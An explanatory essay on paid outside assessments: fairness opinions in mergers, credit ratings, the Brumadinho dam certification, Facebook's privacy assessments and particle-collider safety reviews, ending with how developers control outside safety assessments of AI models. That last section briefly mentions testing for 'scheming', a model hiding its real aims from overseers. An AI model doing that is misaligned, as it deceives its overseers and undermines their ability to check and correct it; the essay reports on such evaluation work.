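A favourable opinion is less reassuring the more often the adviser would also approve an unfair deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boards propose 1,000 deals, of which 800 are fair. Two advisers each approve 99 percent of the fair deals, but one approves 95 percent of the unfair deals and the other only 30 percent.

| | Lenient adviser | Strict adviser |
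|---|---|---|
| Fair deals approved, out of 800 | 792 | 792 |
| Unfair deals approved, out of 200 | 190 | 60 |
| Share of approved deals that are fair | 81% | 93% |
| Deals refused | 18 | 148 |

Before reading any letter, a stockholder could be 80 percent confident that a deal was fair. The lenient adviser's approval raises that to about 81 percent, which is hardly worth the fee. The strict adviser's approval raises it to about 93 percent, even though the two letters could be identical. Both advisers are right about most of the deals they approve, so a bank can't show that its opinions are informative just because most of the deals it approved turned out well.

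A strict adviser is of little use if the client can go elsewhere. Suppose a board with an unsound deal can approach five advisers, each of whom independently approves such deals 30 percent of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one approves is about 83 percent. If the board shows stockholders only a favourable letter, their confidence that the deal is sound should be about 83 percent, instead of the 93 percent justified by approval from a single strict adviser chosen in advance. The letter is then almost as uninformative as one from a single lenient adviser, even though none of the five has lowered its standards.

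Real advisers are not independent in this sense. They use similar methods and the same forecasts, so a bank is more likely to refuse a deal that another bank has already refused, and the true chance of a pass would be lower than 83 percent. But a board may not need five attempts. Bebchuk and Kahan observed that managers could learn which banks' usual methods produce low valuations and hire one of those. That bank would be giving its sincere view, and there would be no refusals to disclose. This kind of assessor shopping, also a familiar complaint about credit ratings, is hard to detect because it consists of one ordinary hiring decision.

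### Do opinions change the deals?

If fairness opinions were pure formalities, deals with them should turn out much like deals without them. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009) tested this in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, using mergers from 1994 to 2003. The opinions that targets bought had no effect on how deals turned out, as critics would predict. Target boards were also the ones that the *Van Gorkom* case made most anxious to have an opinion.

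Fairness opinions did make a difference for buyers. Buyers that had one paid a lower premium over the market price, and those with opinions from several advisers paid even less. But when the deal was announced, shares of buyers with an opinion returned 2.3 percent less than those of buyers without one, and the gap was largest when the buyer was paying a high premium. Kisgen and colleagues took this to mean that investors distrust such deals.

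In *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, Makhija and Narayanan (2007) found that stockholders on both sides valued deals less when the banks advising on the merger also supplied the fairness opinion, though this effect was weaker when the bank had a strong reputation. They also found evidence that boards sought opinions as legal protection against unhappy stockholders, and suggested that boards and bankers "may be complicit" in serving themselves at the stockholders' expense.

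Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied a large hand-collected sample from 1996 to 2011 and contradicted the earlier work. Once she accounted for companies choosing whether to buy an opinion, she no longer found harm to stockholders and found some evidence of a benefit.

That choice makes the question difficult. A buyer's board has less legal reason to obtain an opinion than a target's board does, so the boards that obtain one may be those already worried about the deal. Suppose half of all acquisitions are risky and lower the buyer's share price by 4 percent on average, while the other half are safe and leave it unchanged. Boards buy opinions for 80 percent of the risky deals and 20 percent of the safe ones, and the opinions have no effect. The buyer's share price then falls by an average of 3.2 percent in deals with an opinion and 0.8 percent in the rest. This gap of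 2.4 points is about as large as the one Kisgen and colleagues found, and it arises entirely because boards bought opinions more often for risky deals. Even if each opinion had improved its deal by one percentage point, a simple comparison would still make opinions look harmful.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between deals, such as size and financing, but not for a director's private unease. One way around this is to find an "instrument", something that affects whether a company buys an opinion, or from whom, but does not otherwise affect how the deal turns out. Good instruments are scarce because most things that affect a board's choice of adviser also affect the deal. *The Role of Boutique Advisers in Fairness Opinions* (2026) uses this method to study boutiques, which are smaller, specialised advisers, with hand-collected data on US deals from 2005 to 2016. Boards may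 well turn to a boutique when their main bank has an obvious conflict, so comparing boutique opinions directly with big-bank opinions would mix the effect of the adviser with the effect of the conflict.

The comparison among targets has a further problem, because four in five have an opinion and the remaining fifth are likely to be unusual companies or unusual deals. Finding no difference between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if boards had decided at random whether to get an opinion. The studies don't settle much about the effect of the opinion itself. Liu made the most effort to deal with the selection problem, which is a reason not to base a case against fairness opinions on the 2.3 percent figure.

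### Do the valuations contain information?

A fairness opinion might have no measurable effect on deals and still rest on useful analysis. In *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, Cain and Denis examined the valuations that banks disclosed in negotiated mergers between 1998 and 2005. They reported that share prices moved when a company published the bank's valuation, and that the movement depended on how far the valuation was above or below the offer, so investors had learned something new. The leading banks' valuations were also more accurate than those of lower-ranked banks.

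The same work shows that banks' valuations favor their clients. Buyers' advisers valued targets more highly than the targets' own advisers did, and a high valuation makes the buyer's price look like a bargain. In a doctoral dissertation covering the same years, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, Cain found that buyers' banks valued targets significantly above the offer price, while targets' banks were accurate on average. If accuracy here means matching the price that the parties agreed, the result for targets' banks is not very reassuring, because a bank that worked backwards from that price would also be accurate on average.

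Normally nobody can check a target's valuation directly, because the buyer absorbs the company. Matthew Shaffer got around this by studying deals that fell through unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, after the valuations had become public. The targets stayed on the stock market, so he could see what happened to them. He described the tests in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* before publishing the work in *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* (2024). His full sample covered valuations of public targets from 2006 to 2016 based on discounted cash flow, the method in the worked example above.

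Shaffer found that, among companies whose deals collapsed, those with higher valuations from the banks earned better returns over the medium to long term, even after he allowed for the premium their stockholders had missed. The banks had seen some value that the market price had not captured, perhaps because they had access to confidential information or because careful valuation sometimes beats the market. Shaffer describes this group of deals as small. He also used the later performance of buyers in completed deals to estimate what the targets had been worth to them, and again found that the banks' valuations helped predict that value.

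These results make it unlikely that bankers invent a range around whatever price they are given. If they did, investors would learn nothing from the valuations that they couldn't learn from the price.

### Do banks adjust their valuations to fit?

Shaffer also looked for signs that banks worked backwards from the deal price. He could not observe a target's true value, so he focused on the discount rate, for which finance theory and industry practice give fairly detailed guidance. He estimated the rate each bank should have used and measured how far its actual rate differed. A bank trying to justify a low price would use a rate that is too high, and a bank trying to justify a generous price would use one that is too low.

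Shaffer found that when the agreed premium was 5 percentage points lower, the bank's discount rate was on average 0.1 percentage point higher than the guidance implied. Valuations are very sensitive to this rate. In the example above, raising it from 10 to 10.1 percent reduces the company's value by 1.4 percent, from $1,429 million to about $1,408 million. In a typical valuation in Shaffer's sample, the change was worth about 1.5 percentage points of premium, roughly 30 percent of the 5 points the bank would need to explain away the lower price completely.

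Banks moved about a third of the way towards the answer their clients wanted, at least through the discount rate. They could also have adjusted growth rates or chosen convenient companies for comparison, which a test of discount rates would miss. Shaffer found that the bias shrank in later years, especially at investment banks, and thought the likely reason was the Delaware court's criticism of Goldman Sachs's analysis in *Southern Peru*. If he is right, judges can change how banks do valuations by reading them rather than only checking that they exist.

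The clearest evidence that legal risk influences valuations comes from a change in Delaware law. Stockholders who think a merger price is too low can ask a judge to appraise their shares and order the buyer to pay the appraised value instead. In 2007 a court ruling made this less risky for investors, and a new statute made it more profitable by requiring interest on the award. From 2013 to 2015, nearly a third of Delaware targets faced such a claim, and other merger lawsuits had also become more common there. *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation* (Yost 2024) describes a study in which Yost and three colleagues compared valuations of Delaware targets before and after 2007 with valuations of targets incorporated elsewhere, where the law had not changed.

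The researchers measured slant in two ways. Banks often value a company by comparing it with similar listed companies, known as peers, so the first measure compared how highly the market valued the bank's chosen peers with the other sets it could have picked from the same industry. The second divided the bank's cash-flow valuation by the deal price. After 2007, the peer measure fell by 16.2 percent for Delaware targets relative to other targets, and the cash-flow measure fell by 5.2 percent. In the worked example, a bank could lower its valuation by 5.2 percent just by raising the discount rate from 10 percent to a little under 10.4 percent.

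A lower valuation makes the same offer look better, which is useful if stockholders are likely to sue. The downward slant was stronger where managers' conduct was more open to challenge, such as when they were buying the company themselves, or when the chief executive took part in negotiations and there was no independent committee. After Delaware courts made merger lawsuits much less attractive in late 2015 and early 2016, valuations rose back to about their pre-2008 level.

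This reversal makes the study unusually convincing, because any other event that depressed valuations of Delaware companies around 2007 would also have had to end when the litigation did. The cash-flow result is weaker evidence than the choice of peers, which doesn't depend on the deal price. Merger premiums for Delaware targets rose by about 3 percent after 2007, and a higher deal price would reduce the ratio even if the bank's valuation had not changed. An earlier version of the peer analysis, *Summary of “The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations”* (2021), put the effect at 32.8 percent and found it only in large deals, which suggests that the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

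The lower valuations seem to have worked as protection. Appraisal claims increased by 11.4 percent among Delaware targets whose banks had picked highly valued peers, and by 7 percent among those with low-valued peers. But premiums rose only for the targets with highly valued peers, and fell slightly for the others. Yost treats this as a possible sign that the slanted valuations lowered prices, though weak negotiators may also have chosen both the low price and the low comparisons. If the slant did lower prices, the opinion was worse for stockholders than a useless formality, because the directors' protection came partly at the stockholders' expense.

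A fairness opinion can also assess a deal's fairness to the wrong party, as happened during a boom in mergers with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC is a listed shell company that raises cash from the public and then looks for a private business to merge with. Its public stockholders can take back about $10 a share instead of joining the merger, so the merger is fair to them only if each share will be worth at least $10 afterwards. *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform* (2023) examined every fairness opinion used in SPAC mergers from 2019 to 2023 and found that most assessed whether the deal was fair to the SPAC itself.

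For example, suppose a SPAC raises $800 million by selling 80 million shares at $10, and its founders receive another 20 million shares for almost nothing. The SPAC then has only $8 of cash per share. If it exchanges its cash and shares for a business at exactly the right price, a bank may be correct in calling the merger fair to the SPAC, even though the public stockholders have shares worth $8 when they could have had $10. According to the article, many of these opinions also relied on assumptions that produced implausible valuations.

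### The puzzle about contingent fees

The studies that looked for an effect of contingent fees found none, although critics consider these fees the most obvious source of bias. Cain and Denis found that accuracy did not depend on whether the bank's fee was contingent. According to Cain, buyers' banks were just as optimistic either way. Makhija and Narayanan found that stockholders did not react to the difference.

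One reading is that banks are professional enough to ignore a contingent fee. Bebchuk and Kahan offered another before any of these studies existed, arguing that a bank on a fixed fee also wants the deal to go ahead and the client to return. If both kinds of bank are biased in the same way, comparing them will show no difference, however large the bias. The bias that Shaffer and Yost measured fits this second reading better. Banning contingent fees might therefore achieve less than its supporters hope, because the client would still choose the bank.

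### What the disclosure rule changed

US regulators chose to require disclosure of conflicts rather than ban them. Under FINRA's Rule 5150, which took effect in December 2007 under an earlier number, a fairness opinion letter must disclose contingent pay, unverified information, and any paid relationships the bank has had with either side in the past two years or expects to have. It must also say whether an internal "fairness committee" approved the opinion, and whether the bank considered how much the company's officers and employees would receive from the deal compared with the public stockholders.

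The rule also requires banks to have written procedures for approving opinions. If a bank uses a fairness committee, people outside the deal team must take part in the review, and the bank must have a process for deciding whether its valuation methods are appropriate. Bebchuk and Kahan expected little from such committees. A committee can stop one banker from embarrassing the firm, but when the firm profits from a favourable opinion, the committee has the same reason to approve it as the banker does.

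Some commenters wanted FINRA's rule to require more, and one asked that banks disclose the amount of any contingent fee. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order approving the rule (Federal Register, 2007), FINRA thought it enough for stockholders to know that such a fee existed, and the SEC agreed. Stockholders can often find the amount elsewhere, because separate SEC rules require companies to report what they paid the bank in mergers that go to a stockholder vote. FINRA also made clear that banks did not have to verify anything. A bank that has checked none of the company's figures complies with the rule by saying so in one general sentence.

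Berger and colleagues could test whether disclosure improved because the two regulators covered different deals. Before FINRA's rule, the SEC required these disclosures in mergers, but no regulator required them in tender offers, where the buyer asks stockholders directly for their shares. FINRA's rule covered both. The researchers scored companies' filings by how clearly and specifically they described the bank's conflicts. The rule improved disclosure in tender offers. In mergers, where FINRA was added to the SEC, it made disclosure worse on average, and the effect was stronger in months when the SEC was busy. The researchers interpret this as each regulator relying on the other.

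The two regulators' powers also leave a gap. FINRA supervises the bank, but stockholders read the company's filing, and managers could alter or leave out what the bank disclosed. More fundamentally, the rule doesn't require a better valuation. A stockholder who learns that the bank earns most of its fee at closing has reason to trust the opinion less, but has no other valuation to use instead.

### Deals that end before the letter

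Banks' defenders can fairly object that all this evidence concerns the final letter, which a bank usually signs after the board has settled the price. The useful work may have come weeks earlier, when the bankers told the board that an offer was too low and the directors demanded more or walked away. A bank seldom needs to write a letter calling a friendly deal unfair, because a board that expects such a letter will not bring the deal to a vote.

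If that is how it works, an approval rate near 100 percent does not show whether advisers are strict or lenient. In the 1,000-deal example, the strict adviser refuses 148 deals and the lenient one refuses 18. If boards drop every refused deal before it becomes public, stockholders see only favourable letters from both advisers. Stockholders would need to know how many assignments ended without an opinion to tell the two apart, and FINRA's rule does not require anyone to report that.

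Some evidence suggests that fairness opinions are not just rubber stamps. In the study by Kisgen and colleagues, buyers with opinions paid lower premiums, which is consistent with the analysis having helped them negotiate. But unfavourable early analysis does not always stop a deal. In *Southern Peru*, the committee responded to a bad valuation by changing the comparison. At Rural/Metro, the bankers altered their analysis hours before the board met.

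A record of the earlier work would be more persuasive than the letter, although bankers can prepare that record with a court in mind too. In 1986 a federal appeals court faulted SCM's directors for accepting their bank's opinion too uncritically. Carney recalled seeing the same bankers later make every effort to put on record that further information would not change their opinion. He thought such rulings had given boards a script to follow.

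Carney nevertheless defended fairness opinions, though he conceded most of the critics' case. He wrote that they provide "less information than they do protection", and called them a costly tax that legal rules impose on business. But he believed that a company is worth what a willing buyer will pay, and that judges had become too eager to second-guess directors. If a fairness opinion discouraged judges from doing so, he thought, stockholders were better off. Anyone who shares his confidence in directors and markets can accept that argument, but it should not reassure a stockholder whose directors have a conflict of interest, or one who reads the opinion as independent advice about the price.

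### How well the label fits

"Rubber stamp" accurately describes the sentence at the end of the letter that calls the price fair. The range of defensible prices is so wide, and banks so often have an interest in the deal, that the word "fair" should hardly change a reader's mind. No study has counted how many unfair deals banks would approve, so this judgment rests mainly on how the system works and on the bias that researchers have measured. The finding that targets' opinions had no effect on deals also supports this judgment, subject to the reservations about selection.

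The analysis behind a fairness opinion is more than a rubber stamp, because bankers' valuations moved share prices and helped to predict how companies would perform after their deals collapsed. The valuations were also biased towards the agreed price, and the bias changed with the risk of being sued. A director can still learn a good deal from a biased adviser by reading the board book, asking why the bank chose its comparable companies and discount rate, and comparing the answers with the company's earlier forecasts. Shaffer's evidence suggests that banks do more honest work when they expect a judge to ask the same questions.

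## How have commissioned risk assessments performed in other fields?

Companies and laboratories also pay outsiders to report that a bond will probably be repaid, that a dam will hold, that users' data is protected, or that an experiment will not destroy the Earth. The people who suffer if such a report is wrong have often never heard of it, and they can't sell their shares and leave. Researchers can check these reports more easily than fairness opinions, because they can observe whether a bond defaults or a dam fails, but not what a company was worth on the day its board sold it.

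### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who had not paid.

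Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the period between the two switches as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so differences in bond quality could not explain the result.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
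| After 1974 | Issuers | Issuers | About the same |

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods or leniency would not produce that pattern.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies that investors still paid. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, and a company that pays for its rating may be more willing to share financial information. The two findings are compatible, since S&P could have learned more about all its clients and still favoured those that paid best.

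Charging investors for credit ratings instead does not remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants who rated companies for investors leaned towards ratings that suited their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Holders of the senior claims were paid first, so those claims could be safe even if many borrowers were risky. The banks paid credit rating agencies to rate each claim, but usually paid the full fee only if the sale went ahead. They could also show a draft deal to several agencies before choosing one.

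The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities its top rating, triple-A, between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

The fees explain only part of this. Senior claims are safe as long as borrowers in different places don't all default together, and the agencies' models made too little allowance for a nationwide fall in house prices. Honest analysts could make that mistake. But Moody's employees testified that after the company listed on the stock market, managers encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share. Analysts under such pressure have little reason to look for flaws in a profitable model.

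Critics quoted in *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) argue that issuer fees distort ratings more when agencies have less fear of losing their reputation or paying penalties. That may be why mortgage securities turned out so much worse than corporate bonds. Agencies had built their reputations on corporate bond ratings, which anyone could check against decades of defaults, whereas the newer mortgage products had never been through a nationwide housing slump.

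The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends charging issuers for ratings, points out that even among mortgage securities, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But ratings can rank securities correctly and still greatly understate the risk of each one. Suppose investors expect defaults on 0.1 percent of triple-A securities, 1 percent of middling ones and 5 percent of the worst, and the true figures are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The order is right, but triple-A securities defaulted a hundred times as often as buyers expected.

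Regulators had also given ratings legal weight. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds were largely restricted to buying them. A fund manager who doubted a triple-A rating could still use it to satisfy the rules and to defend the purchase afterwards, so the rating provided procedural cover as well as advice. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations.

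### The Brumadinho dam

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, stored waste from an iron-ore mine behind a dam near Brumadinho. Brazilian rules required Vale to submit regular declarations from engineers that the dam was stable. In 2018 it obtained them from the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, and the flood of mud killed about 270 people.

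Before they signed, the engineers were worried about liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. In May 2018 one of them, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass the liquefaction analysis and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. Investigators obtained the email after the collapse.

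The engineers' analysis put the dam's safety factor, its strength divided by the load on it, at 1.09. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. At 1.3, the material can be 23 percent weaker than the engineers think before the dam fails, but at 1.09 it can be only about 8 percent weaker. The declaration gave only the conclusion that the dam was stable. Anyone who wanted to know how safe it was had to read the analysis, just as the directors of a company for sale have to read the analysis behind a fairness opinion.

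Nearly eight years later, courts in two countries are still working out who was responsible. About 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for some €600 million. Their lawyer says that Brazilian staff presented their concerns to a German engineer and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards, Knauth (2026) reported in *Unfall* from a hearing on December 2. TÜV SÜD has always denied liability and maintains that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. One of the Brazilian engineers testified that staff saw the German engineer as a kind of superior. This matters because the court wants to establish whether the German parent company bears any responsibility for what happened in Brazil, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). Technical reports that the court commissioned had not arrived by late November.

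The criminal cases are moving slowly too. Munich prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 without deciding whether to bring charges, and they have only until January 2029 to do so, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a December 1, 2026 statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims. In Brazil, a criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff began in February 2026. Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that a Brazilian high court reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive in June, and that three TÜV SÜD engineers had asked the same court to dismiss the prosecution.

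A signed declaration was enough to satisfy the rules while the dam stood, but the declarations did not protect Vale for long after it collapsed. In 2021 Vale agreed to pay about $7 billion in compensation and repairs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2022, alleging that it had manipulated dam audits and misled investors about safety, and Vale settled for $55.9 million. The victims' lawyers argue that if the engineers had refused to sign, the authorities would have evacuated the area and people would not have gone into the mine.

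### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about how private their information was. The settlement required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported that the company's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

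During this period an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, offered Facebook users a personality quiz, which about 300,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends, and Kogan passed the data he gathered to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 found the privacy controls effective, and most users heard nothing about the transfer until newspapers published the story in March 2018.

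PwC may have correctly answered the question it was asked. In an assessment based on management's assertions, managers describe their own controls and state that they work, and the assessor checks whether the evidence supports that statement. In a full audit, the auditor applies standards the company did not write, decides what to examine, and looks for evidence from outside the company.

For example, suppose managers say they have a process to deal with apps that misuse data. An assessor can read the policy, interview staff and look at some completed cases, then correctly report that the process exists and that staff follow it. An auditor would instead choose some apps and find out what their developers had done with the data. PwC did test Facebook's controls rather than rely entirely on the company's word, but Facebook had largely defined them.

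A full audit might still have missed Kogan's transfer of the data, because it happened outside Facebook's systems. But Facebook had openly chosen to give apps access to friends' data, and a reviewer free to set the questions could have challenged that choice.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the earlier settlement, so the favourable reports gave it no lasting protection. But the FTC had been receiving those reports for years and opened its investigation only after the newspaper stories. They may have helped Facebook by giving the FTC no reason to look more closely. Under the new settlement, assessors must gather and test evidence themselves, must not rely primarily on what managers tell them, and can lose the job if the FTC objects to them.

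### Safety reviews of particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a collider that would smash heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had already said publicly that such a disaster was "not plausible", according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, studied the question at about the same time. CERN also had a stake in the answer, because it was planning similar experiments.

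Both groups argued partly from cosmic rays, fast particles that constantly strike objects in space. In the revised Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimated that cosmic-ray iron nuclei had struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times over its history. Since the Moon still exists, such collisions can't often produce dangerous strangelets. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. The physicists therefore needed further assumptions to turn the Moon's survival into a limit on the risk. They also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form at all, and considered those reasons sufficient.

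Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but objected to how the physicists had presented their limits. The Brookhaven group wrote in the first version of its review that some of its calculations left "a comfortable margin of error", but one of them showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was below about 1 in 10,000. After Kent complained, the group deleted the phrase and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

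The CERN group's main limit on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth was 2 in 100 million over its ten-year life. Kent pointed out that, with 6 billion people on Earth, a risk that high would be equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called this calculation "absurd". His group had also written that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so the limit did not rule out the almost certain destruction of the Earth in that time.

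Kent's arithmetic shows that experts in physics had given poor advice on a question outside their field, how much risk the public should accept. It doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because a limit on a risk is not an estimate of it. According to Kent, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, describes the errors in both groups' papers as serious and as unfairly playing down the risk, and notes that the press did not return to the story. Kent wanted acceptable limits on risk to be generally agreed in advance, based on majority opinion rather than the personal criteria of the scientists a laboratory chose to consult. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. In an earlier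 paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he had suggested appointing a second team to play devil's advocate.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so people would find the planet intact even if such disasters were common. The Earth's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the date of the Earth's formation, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

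CERN's management commissioned a new review in 2008, before starting the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Although most of the authors were insiders, their case was strong. They answered the fear that the collider might create tiny black holes with several arguments, each needed only if the previous one failed. Established physics implies that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones trapped inside the Earth and the Sun. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. CERN published the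 arguments in full, so outside physicists could check them, whereas the public saw only a redacted version of PwC's assessment of Facebook, and only after the scandal.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider reviews to make a general point. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, that figure assumes that their analysis is sound. The overall risk has to include the possibility that it isn't:

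Risk = (risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the analysis is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-100 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten times the figure the experts reported. The total is about 11 in a million, and a more reassuring report would barely change it:

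| Risk the experts report | Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 in a million |

Making a flaw in the analysis ten times less likely removes most of the danger, but lowering the reported risk a thousandfold hardly helps. A buyer who wants to know whether something is safe should therefore pay other people to look for flaws in the analysis. A buyer who only needs a document to show a regulator has no reason to do this, because a lower reported risk looks better.

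A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Experts have also made serious mistakes in practice. In 1954, US weapons designers expected a nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked one of the reactions.

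The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the analysis is flawed. A wrong argument can have a true conclusion, so the collider might have been safe even if every page of the review had contained an error. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really knows what figure to use for colliders. Engineers have a better idea for dams, because dams have failed before, so the argument is stronger there. A small chance that the experts are mistaken also matters much less when the risk they report is high, such as a 10 percent chance of failure.

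Some physicists would say their case is too strong for this to matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's 2008 review, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. But no human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so a listener can learn little from the figure except that Mangano saw no danger.

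Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two analyses each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. CERN's successive arguments about black holes work this way, although they share some physics and so aren't completely independent. For the same reason, hiring a second assessor adds little if that assessor uses the first one's data and methods.

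### Failures, successes and company accounts

These cases are well known because something went wrong or somebody objected. Few people have heard of the certified dams that are still standing, so Brumadinho can show how a certificate fails but not how often. A safe outcome can also make a wrong assessment look right. If the chance of disaster at Brookhaven had really been 1 in 10,000, the collider would still almost certainly have run safely.

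Some of the evidence avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues compared ratings of the same bonds without picking out the ones that failed. Brazil's dams also offer a rough check. When mining companies next had to file stability declarations, two months after the collapse, the national mining agency stopped more than 50 dams from taking further waste because they lacked a valid one. Some owners may have been late with their paperwork. But the dams could hardly have changed much in half a year, so engineers probably became less willing to sign after seeing colleagues arrested for it.

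The audit of company accounts is probably the most widely trusted form of paid certification. The company pays the auditor, as in most of the cases above, but several things limit the company's influence. Auditors follow standards that the company did not write, and they check important figures with outsiders, for example by asking a bank for an account's balance. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a committee of independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor and barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and penalise bad work. Investors can also sue auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the Board, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

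Congress passed that law because audits of the energy company Enron had failed badly, and audits still sometimes fail. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of the company's reported cash did not exist. EY had reportedly relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank.

Auditors and their regulators can learn from such failures because thousands of companies publish audited accounts every year, and false figures often come to light when a company runs out of cash or a new manager looks through the books. Regulators can then compare what the auditor did with what the auditor should have done, and change the standards. People who assess the risk of very rare disasters get almost no such feedback, so an assessor could be careless for decades without anyone finding out.

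## Who controls an outside safety assessment of an AI model?

AI developers control most of the terms of an outside safety assessment. A developer normally decides whether an assessor sees a model before release, what the assessor may examine, and which confidential facts the report can include. Assessors have obtained some rights, including the right to tell readers when a developer has removed something from a report. The terms differ from one assignment to the next, even for the same assessor and developer.

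### How assessors get the work

The industry's own account is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to the report, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge when that is. An assessor may re-run the developer's tests or check whether the results support the developer's conclusions. Some assessors bring their own tests. METR measures how much AI research a model can do unaided, while Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers.

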